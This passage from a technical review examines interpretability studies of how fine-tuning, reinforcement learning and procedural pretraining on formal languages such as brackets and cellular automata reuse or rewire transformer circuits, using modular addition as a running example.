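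To locate the improvement, the researchers introduced *cross-model activation patching*, which copies the output of one group of heads from the fine-tuned model into the original while both process the same prompt. Copying the value fetchers' output raised Llama-7B to the level of the fine-tuned models, and copying the output of the heads that transmit the position gave a smaller but substantial gain. These gains suggest that the original and fine-tuned models encode the information in compatible ways, although fine-tuning could have changed that.

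The value fetchers come last in the circuit, so their output in Goat already reflects every improvement in the earlier groups. The patch therefore shows that the improvement is complete by that stage, but it doesn't show that the improvement arises there. A better test would run Goat's value fetchers on the output of Llama's earlier groups.

Nothing in this experiment shows what happened to the circuit for arithmetic, the task on which Goat and FLoat actually trained.

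### Connections that change more than components

The best evidence on whether fine-tuning rewires circuits comes from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They argue that earlier work found little change because it studied tasks that models could already do. They chose arithmetic tasks that Pythia-1.4B did badly, including addition and subtraction, least common multiples and number sequences. Fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy on addition and subtraction from 46.9% to 96.8% for numbers up to 100, and from 9.9% to 63.6% for numbers up to 500.

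Most runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains a correction BA that is added to it. If W is 2,048 × 2,048 and the rank is 8, B and A have 32,768 entries in total, compared with 4.2 million in W. Full fine-tuning led to similar trends.

At each of several checkpoints, they scored the connections with EAP-IG and kept the top 5%. A "new" connection in this analysis is one whose score has risen above the cut-off. The physical connection was there all along. They then computed a change rate:

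change rate = (1/n) Σₜ (changes from checkpoint t to t+1) / (size of the initial circuit)

The rate of change counts additions and removals between successive checkpoints. For addition and subtraction, sequences, and least common multiples, the rate for connections was two to three times the rate for components. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, but compared them only on addition and subtraction. Connections changed more than components in both models, though they don't report by what factor. Most of the changes were in the middle and later layers.

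Finding that connections change two or three times as much as components is weaker evidence of rewiring than it seems. A component normally counts as part of a circuit if at least one of its connections does. Suppose each connection drops out independently with probability 0.3. A component with two connections then drops out with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so connections would change more than three times as much as components even if the changes were pure noise. The change rate can also count the same connection repeatedly if its score keeps crossing the cut-off. Because extraction is unreliable, the comparison also needs a missing baseline, the amount of change between repeated extractions from one unchanged model.

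The choice of corrupted inputs also affects the results. For addition and subtraction, Wang and colleagues changed the operation but kept the numbers. A component that only processes the numbers behaves the same on the original and corrupted inputs, so EAP-IG gives it a score near zero. This may be one reason the early layers hardly seem to change.

A practical test gives better support for their account. They gave LoRA a higher rank in the five layers where connections had changed most, and compared this with doing the same in five random layers. On number sequences, accuracy was 92.2% with the chosen layers and 81.7% with the random ones. On addition and subtraction up to 300, it was 82.7% and 77.5%. These figures are averages over five runs. This suggests that the layers that change most matter for learning, but on some tasks the chosen layers also had higher learning rates, which could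 explain part of the gain.

### Why the three results can all hold

Jain and colleagues studied what happened to an old task that fine-tuning had displaced, Prakash and colleagues studied a task that improved as a side effect of fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues studied the task the model was learning. A model could keep its old abilities while its circuit for the new task changes a great deal.

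The two studies also measured change at different levels. Prakash and colleagues left all MLPs and all connections among the 72 heads in place, so they would not have detected a change in how information travels between those heads. Wang and colleagues measured which connections had high scores, but not what information those connections carried. An attention head could keep the same function while gaining several new connections.

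Sum-then-reduce would fit all three descriptions. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B would *reuse* the neurons that compute 70 + 60 = 130. It would then pass the sum to a new reduction step in the later layers, and EAP-IG would show this change as *rewiring*. If deleting that step made the model answer 130 again, the step would also be a *wrapper*. A model that had rebuilt the clock might also show reuse and rewiring, for instance by using its old attention heads to bring the numbers together, but no small deletion should make it answer 130. The wrapper test is therefore the most informative of the three for modular addition.

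The base model's initial accuracy on the task probably matters too, as Wang and colleagues argue. Llama-7B already answered two thirds of the entity-tracking prompts correctly, while Pythia-1.4B got only a tenth of the largest sums right. Before fine-tuning, Pythia's circuit for those sums mostly produced wrong answers, so fine-tuning had less to preserve. Wang and colleagues' five number ranges would allow a direct test within one model. If poor initial ability causes rewiring, the change rate should rise steadily as the upper limit on the sums increases from 100 to 500, after allowing for noise in the extraction.

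Learning rate is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement. It decided the outcome in the compiled models, but Wang and colleagues found similar changes with LoRA at a rate of about 0.0003 and with full fine-tuning at rates below 0.00001. These rates aren't directly comparable because LoRA trains different parameters, but the results don't suggest that rewiring needs large updates.

### Effects on tasks that share a circuit

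Even a small wrapper can do harm, depending on what it is attached to. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last letter of a string, depending on solved examples in the prompt, and then fine-tuned them to refuse one of the two tasks. When both tasks ran through the same attention block, the models also began to refuse the task they were supposed to keep. This happened much less when the tasks had largely separate circuits.

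Activation patching showed that refusal depended on the components that had mattered most for copying, so fine-tuning had changed more than the final readout. This agrees with the finding that fine-tuned models build on their existing circuits, but it fits poorly with the view that fine-tuning only adds a thin wrapper around them.

The same could happen with sums. If modular and ordinary addition share the 28 neurons in Llama's layer 18, fine-tuning on modular sums could make the model apply the modulus to ordinary sums too, and answer 17 to a plain "70 + 60 =". Mixing some ordinary sums into the fine-tuning data would probably limit this, but it would also make the model more likely to keep its ordinary addition, which would bias the experiment towards reuse.

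### Reinforcement learning

All the fine-tuning described so far used examples with known answers, while reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model produces itself. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. This might preserve existing circuits better, because the model can only learn from answers it already sometimes gives.

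*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tested this on tic-tac-toe, whose correct moves follow from exact rules. In models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO changed which features dominated the middle layers but neither added nor removed information about the seven concepts the study examined. The models improved by relying more on cues in the prompt, though they might also have learned an abstraction that the study did not test for.

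Work on mathematical reasoning reaches similar conclusions but finds more change in which components matter. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared the attention heads that became important during training. The set stayed fairly stable under ordinary supervised fine-tuning, whereas under GRPO new heads kept joining and those that didn't improve the reward dropped out. The paper still concludes that GRPO mostly re-optimises existing pathways. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) used edge attribution patching and found that information flow became more redundant and more flexible after reinforcement learning. If this also holds for modular addition, deleting a few neurons might fail to expose a wrapper because other components take over, which would make the deletion test less reliable after reinforcement learning than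 after supervised fine-tuning.

None of these studies used modular addition. An experiment that did would need a base model that gets at least some modular sums right, because a model that never produces the right remainder would earn no reward.

### A grokked circuit and new facts

Even a circuit that survives fine-tuning may not work on new material. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two-step questions such as "When was Barack's wife born?" The model must identify the wife, Michelle, and then find her year of birth. The paper used a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, because standard transformers are poor at combining separately learned facts in this way.

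The training data contained 40,000 artificial facts. The model was trained on each fact individually, but 2,000 of them never appeared in a two-step question. The model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. The logit lens showed that, over the next 200,000 steps, it began to find the right intermediate entity for questions about the 2,000 held-out facts. It used that entity reliably to reach the answer only after about a million steps.

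He and colleagues then fine-tuned the grokked model on 2,000 new facts, together with some old facts and two-step questions about the old ones. The circuit transferred only partly. The model could often answer at once if the new fact came first and an old one second. If the new fact came second, the model found the right intermediate entity but could not get from there to the answer without either another long period of grokking or much more data on the new facts.

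This is probably because the second step can only use facts that training has already connected to it. When every fact appeared in both positions of two-step questions from the start, the model learned the same circuit within 300,000 training steps. When the researchers added questions with the held-out facts in the second position only, accuracy still rose late, as in grokking, but the model did not reach its answers through the intermediate entity, so a late rise in accuracy does not prove that the expected circuit has formed. The model also failed to combine new facts with old ones after fine-tuning.

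A circuit for modular addition also has an input side and an output side, and these might transfer unequally, even though sums can be derived from a rule and facts such as Michelle's year of birth cannot. Researchers could teach a fine-tuned model a new symbol for 57, using only ordinary statements about its value, and then test the symbol separately as a term in modular sums and as the answer. If the model could use the symbol only as a term, its circuit would have the same limitation that He and colleagues found.

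## Algorithmic data first, text afterwards

In procedural pretraining, a model trains on rule-generated data before any text, so language does not shape the circuits it forms at that stage. Training on text then changes all the weights and does not penalize forgetting the original task. If some of the early components survive and the model's language ability depends on them, the same components can be used for both an exact rule and natural language.

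### The rules

The table shows the main kinds of data, with an arrow between input and answer where the task has both.

| Data | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets (k-Dyck) | ( [ { } ] ) | The bracket that opened last closes first |
| Crossing brackets (k-Shuffle Dyck) | ( [ { ] ) } | Every bracket closes, in any order |
| Copying | 1 2 3 → 1 2 3 | Repeat the input |
| Set | 1 2 2 → 1 2 | Remove duplicates and keep the order |
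| Union | 1 2, 2 3 → 1 2 3 | Join two lists and remove duplicates |
| Stack | 1 2 3 P → 2 1 | P removes the newest item; list the rest, newest first |
| Cellular automaton | 00010 → 00110 | Update each cell from its own value and its two neighbours' |

The letter k stands for the number of bracket types. The automaton in the example is Rule 110, and applying it again gives 01110.

The two bracket languages look alike but require different computations. With nested brackets, only the most recent bracket still open may close, so a model must track the order in which brackets opened. With crossing brackets, any open bracket may close, so the model only needs to count the open brackets of each type.

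### Which formal languages help

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, expected two properties of the data to matter: hierarchical dependencies, like those in natural language, and a rule that a transformer can learn well enough to apply to longer sequences. They judged the second by whether the rule can be written in C-RASP, a restricted programming language based on counting, in which every program has an equivalent transformer. One-type brackets and crossing brackets have both properties. Nested brackets of several types are hierarchical but cannot be written in C-RASP, and copying has neither property.

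They trained models with 160 million parameters on formal data and then on web text for 10,000 steps, or about 665 million tokens. Their measure of the benefit is

saving = (y₁ − y₂) / x

where x is the number of first-stage steps, and y₁ and y₂ are the numbers of text steps needed to reach the same loss without and with a first stage. If 500 steps on brackets and 6,000 on text match 10,000 steps on text alone, each bracket step saves 8 text steps, and the whole run is 35% shorter.

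The next table shows results for each formal language at its best duration. The grammar test checks whether the model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Retrieval loss measures how badly the model predicts a list of nouns that appeared earlier in the passage.

| First stage | Text loss | Text steps saved per step | Grammar | Retrieval loss |
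|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | – | 71.0% | 3.393 |
| One-type brackets | 3.760 | 3.0 | 71.7% | 3.373 |
| Nested brackets | 3.743 | 3.6 | 71.9% | 3.338 |
| Crossing brackets | 3.741 | 7.2 | 71.8% | 3.297 |
| Copying | 3.792 | −0.3 | 71.4% | 3.341 |
| Other web text | 3.754 | 6.7 | 71.0% | 3.354 |
| Random integers | 3.798 | −6.0 | 71.2% | 3.409 |

A first stage on crossing brackets saved the most text, but one on ordinary web text saved nearly as much, so most of the saving at this size isn't specific to brackets. Hu and colleagues point out that a first stage on text differs from training for longer, because the learning rate warms up separately in each stage. The extra warm-up can't be the whole explanation, since a first stage on random integers made the model worse. The improvement in retrieval is clearer than the one in grammar, where the gains are under one percentage point and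 the standard deviations across runs are of similar size.

The bracket rule itself seems to matter. Hu and colleagues generated sequences that matched the crossing brackets in how often single symbols, pairs or triples occur, but did not follow the rule. These sequences helped less than the crossing brackets did, though the ones that matched triples helped more than the ones that matched pairs or single symbols.

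A one-billion-parameter model trained first on crossing brackets needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that training on text alone reached after 1.63 billion, a saving of 33%. Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, repeated this comparison with three random seeds and found an average saving of 29%. In their runs, one-type brackets gave no consistent benefit, although these brackets have both properties that Hu and colleagues considered important. A bracket language with extra markers that show which bracket closes which saved 31% of the tokens, although C-RASP cannot express it. The two properties are therefore a poor guide to which data will help.

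### Testing whether the same heads stay in use

Hu and colleagues pruned attention heads in the 160-million-parameter model to test whether it still used what it had learned from brackets, since needing less text doesn't show that it does.

1. After training on crossing brackets, they searched for the half of the attention heads that best preserved performance on brackets. They replaced the output of every other head with its average.
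2. They restored the full network and trained it on text.
3. In the text-trained network, they again kept only the heads chosen in step 1 and measured text loss and grammar.

The controls were random sets of the same number of heads, and the half that step 1 had discarded. The heads chosen on brackets did significantly better than the random sets, and the discarded half did poorly. The chosen heads still fell short of the full network, so other heads contribute to language too. Keeping only the chosen heads hurt judgements about word forms more than judgements about syntax and meaning, which fits the idea that the bracket heads mainly handle sentence structure. But the bracket stage had also improved judgements about word forms, so some of its benefit lies outside those heads.

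The result is good evidence that heads important for brackets tend to be important for text later, but weaker evidence that bracket training made them important. The random sets contained the same number of heads but not necessarily the same number in each layer. If heads in some layers matter more for any kind of data, the pruning would favour those layers and beat a random choice without any transfer. A stronger control would be to train a second network, from the same random weights, only on text and keep the same heads. If those heads did equally well there, their advantage would come from their position or initial weights.

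### Different rules improve different skills

In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the specific skills that rule-generated data can teach. Most of their transformers had only two layers, four attention heads per layer and a width of 16. They trained each network first on one kind of rule-generated data, then on a second task such as recall, sorting ten numbers or ordinary addition. In the recall task, the model reads 30 pairs of markers and values and must give the value paired with a queried marker.

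To locate the useful weights, they used *partial weight transfer*. They copied only the attention layers, or only the MLPs, from the first-stage network into a new one with otherwise random weights, then trained all of its weights on the second task. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten runs. For addition, accuracy is the share of correct digits in the answer.

| First stage | Second task | No first stage | All weights | Attention only | MLPs only |
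|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets, 4 types | Recall | 11.3% | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Copying | Recall | 11.3% | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Set | Sorting | 82.7% | 93.5% | 98.1% | 73.5% |
| Set | Addition, 5 digits | 59.1% | 53.4% | 81.1% | 59.6% |
| Nested brackets, 16 types | Addition, 5 digits | 59.1% | 87.8% | 59.2% | 60.0% |
| Rule 110 | Addition, 10 digits, reversed | 76.4% | 91.1% | 75.5% | 70.5% |

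The most striking result is in the second row, where copying evidently produced attention layers that are almost ideal for recall, but the rest of the network interfered with recall. Testing only the whole model would not have revealed this. A useful part of a modular addition circuit could likewise seem useless because of the weights around it. The last row is less certain because results for the networks without a first stage had a standard deviation of 23 points.

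Pretraining on nested brackets helped only when all the weights were transferred together. Shinnick and colleagues interpret such results in terms of attention and MLPs, but full transfer could also include the positional embeddings, which encode each token's position. It probably did here, because the 128-token bracket sequences were long enough to cover the 61 positions of the recall task. In both partial transfers, these embeddings were random. Transferring the attention layers together with the positional embeddings would show whether the MLPs are needed. This is worth testing because in Jia's modular addition experiments, the attention and MLP weights were useless without the matching embeddings or unembedding.

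Parts from different networks can also work together. A network with attention layers trained on set data and MLPs trained on Rule 110 reached 94% on recall, 80% on 5-digit addition, 83% on reversed addition and 99% on sorting. Each source network did badly on at least one of these tasks.

### Controls for the scale of the weights

Training changes the typical size of a network's weights, and this alone can make later learning easier. To test this, Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but not their arrangement. The next table uses the best first-stage data and type of transfer for each task. The last column shows how often a slightly wider network predicted the final token of a passage from a children's story.

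| Initial weights | Recall | Addition | Sorting | Story text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3% | 59.1% | 82.7% | 40.2% |
| Pretrained | 98.9% | 87.8% | 98.7% | 41.6% |
| Pretrained, then shuffled | 17.2% | 61.0% | 94.2% | 41.1% |

Shuffling the weights removed nearly all of the benefit for recall and addition, so their arrangement matters for those tasks. But the shuffled weights kept 0.9 of the 1.4 points gained on story text and 11.5 of the 16 gained on sorting. Much of the benefit for language in this small network could therefore come from better-sized weights. Shinnick and colleagues acknowledge that story text and sorting benefit partly from weight size.

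They also added random noise to the weights and reported that more noise consistently reduced the benefit. That holds for recall, but the scores on reversed addition were 90% without noise, 74% with a little and 91% with more, which is too erratic to support a conclusion.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the first stage helps only by making attention sharper, that is, by concentrating it on a few positions. Copying only the three sharpest heads preserved the benefit of copying all the attention layers. But when the researchers forced three heads in a new network to be equally sharp, the network did much worse on recall, so it matters which positions the heads attend to.

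Larger models provide better evidence that the effect on language isn't only due to the scale of the weights. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained weights with an initialisation that imitated simple statistics of those weights, and the pretrained weights did better.

### Gains on text, code and mathematics

Jiang and colleagues repeat the small-model results, including the rise in recall from about 10% to 98% after bracket data, and extend them to ordinary pretraining. They first trained models of about 124 million parameters on 2.1 million tokens of rule-generated data, equal to 0.3% of the web text, 0.2% of the code and 0.1% of the mathematics problems that followed. This clearly improved the models. Models given a first stage matched the loss of models trained without it using only 55% of the web text, 67% of the code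 or 86% of the mathematics, although the mathematics result needed 10.4 million first-stage tokens.

The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on union data first. Perplexity fell from 28.8 to 27.3 on web text and from 3.45 to 3.36 on code. With 82 million first-stage tokens, about 1% of the later data, the model needed 66% of the web text or 75% of the code to match the model trained without a first stage.

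Union data barely affected recall in the two-layer networks, whichever weights the researchers transferred. A task's effect on a small diagnostic test therefore doesn't predict its value for text. Crossing brackets also did little for recall in these networks, though they were the best formal language for text in Hu and colleagues' experiments. However, the two-layer networks saw at most 16 bracket types instead of 64.

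### Whether attention or MLPs carry the benefit

Jiang and colleagues found that the best parts of the model to transfer depended on the later data. For code without comments, transferring only the attention layers gave the largest gains. For natural language, transferring only the MLPs worked best, and the model then needed 42% of the web text instead of 55%. For documented code and math word problems, which combine language with strict structure, transferring the whole model was better overall.

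Lee and colleagues found almost the opposite for natural language. They first trained the model on data from neural cellular automata, in which a small random network sets the update rule for a grid of cells. Resetting the attention layers before text training hurt performance the most, while keeping the MLPs and normalisation layers made the model worse on web text.

Differences in the data could explain the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues used short sequences that all follow one rule, which the MLPs can store. In the data of Lee and colleagues, every sequence has its own rule, which the model must work out from earlier grids, so storing one rule in the MLPs would help little. If so, neither attention nor MLPs always carries the algorithmic structure. Modular addition with a fixed modulus resembles the data of Jiang and colleagues, because its rule never changes.

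Lee and colleagues also searched for heads that attend to the token right after an earlier occurrence of the current token, a step in continuing a repeated sequence. Models trained on automata had 22 times as many of these heads as models with random weights. This goes further than showing that attention layers help, because it identifies a mechanism that the model could plausibly reuse on text. Tracking these heads through text training and then removing them would test whether the model does reuse them.

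### Longer training and larger models

An early advantage might disappear when a model trains on much more text. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a 254-million-parameter model on brackets, on a mixture of set, sort and union data, or on logical derivations, and then on about 100 billion tokens of text. Final perplexity was 11.18 without a first stage and between 11.07 and 11.09 with one, a difference of at most 1%. Lee and colleagues still found a difference of about 6% in a three-billion-parameter model trained on a similar amount of text. The smaller model received roughly 400 tokens per parameter and the larger one 33, so the benefit may fade only when a model has far more text than it needs, though the two studies also used different first-stage data.

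Cheng and colleagues also found that the model trained on logic still organised its activity differently at the end, with more of the variation in fewer directions. The first stage therefore had a lasting effect, but this difference could persist even if no component still carried out logical derivations.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on several mixtures of text, code and mathematics. In models of up to three billion parameters, a first stage on crossing brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.4 points, depending on size, while a first stage on ordinary text changed it by at most 0.4. The effect was so more specific to brackets than in the 160-million-parameter models of Hu and colleagues. The gain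 from brackets was still 1.2 to 1.6 points after 100 billion tokens in the three-billion-parameter models, and it averaged 0.6 points in the largest model. Most settings had only one run.

Grammar did not improve reliably. The gain exceeded its variation across checkpoints in only 1 of 12 combinations of model size and text, compared with 7 of 12 for retrieval. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that bracket training teaches models to retrieve information from far back in a passage, not grammar. This challenges the view that the heads kept by Hu and colleagues transfer a grammatical skill. Heads that find earlier words could help with grammar simply because grammatical judgements often depend on those words.

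The retrieval explanation also has problems. It rests partly on a comparison of four tasks, three of which improved the benchmark scores, while the fourth, set data, lowered them by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that the three useful tasks require finding a specific earlier position, while set data only requires remembering which tokens have appeared. But a model can predict crossing brackets by counting, and it must keep track of positions to list a set's items in their original order. Set data also produced attention layers that were very good at recall in the two-layer networks.

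The amount of training could explain the harm instead. Yamaguchi and colleagues used about one billion tokens in the first stage, roughly 500 times the 2.1 million that were enough for Jiang and colleagues, who found that set data helped the model learn text most after a moderate amount of training and less when the model learned the task too well. The token embeddings are another possible explanation, because Yamaguchi and colleagues appear to have kept them between stages, while Jiang and colleagues reset them. Training the same model on different amounts of set data, with and without the reset, would separate these explanations.

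### Whether the original algorithm survives

None of these experiments shows that an algorithm learned from algorithmic data still runs after text training. A head that matched brackets could later link verbs to their subjects, and pruning would find it important both before and after text training. The head might still perform the same operation on new inputs, or text training might have changed the operation and used the old one only as a convenient starting point. Evidence about which components matter can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could test the text-trained model on brackets again and use activation patching to check whether the heads selected by pruning still carry the same information as before.

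None of the experiments used modular addition either, and it may transfer less well. Most of the useful tasks involve finding, comparing or copying tokens at other positions, which predicting text constantly requires. In modular addition, attention only has to bring two numbers together. The distinctive part of the clock algorithm is its arithmetic on circles, and training on ordinary text does little to preserve circles that fit a modulus of 113.

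To test this directly, researchers could train a model on addition modulo 113 until it generalised, then save its embedding and unembedding matrices. They would next train the model on text with new matrices and, at regular intervals, put the old ones into a copy and test it on sums. High accuracy would mean that the layers between the matrices still perform addition. If accuracy fell to chance, the researchers could train the copy on sums, with the old matrices in place, to see whether anything useful remained. The control would be a model trained only on text and given the same matrices. If the first model relearned the sums no faster than the control learned them, text training would have erased whatever was useful in those layers.

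The circuit might survive training on text without being used for language. To test whether the model uses it, researchers would also have to remove the directions that carry the circuit's frequencies and measure the loss on text without numbers. If the loss rose more than it did after removing equally active random directions, the model would be using part of its modular-addition circuit for language.
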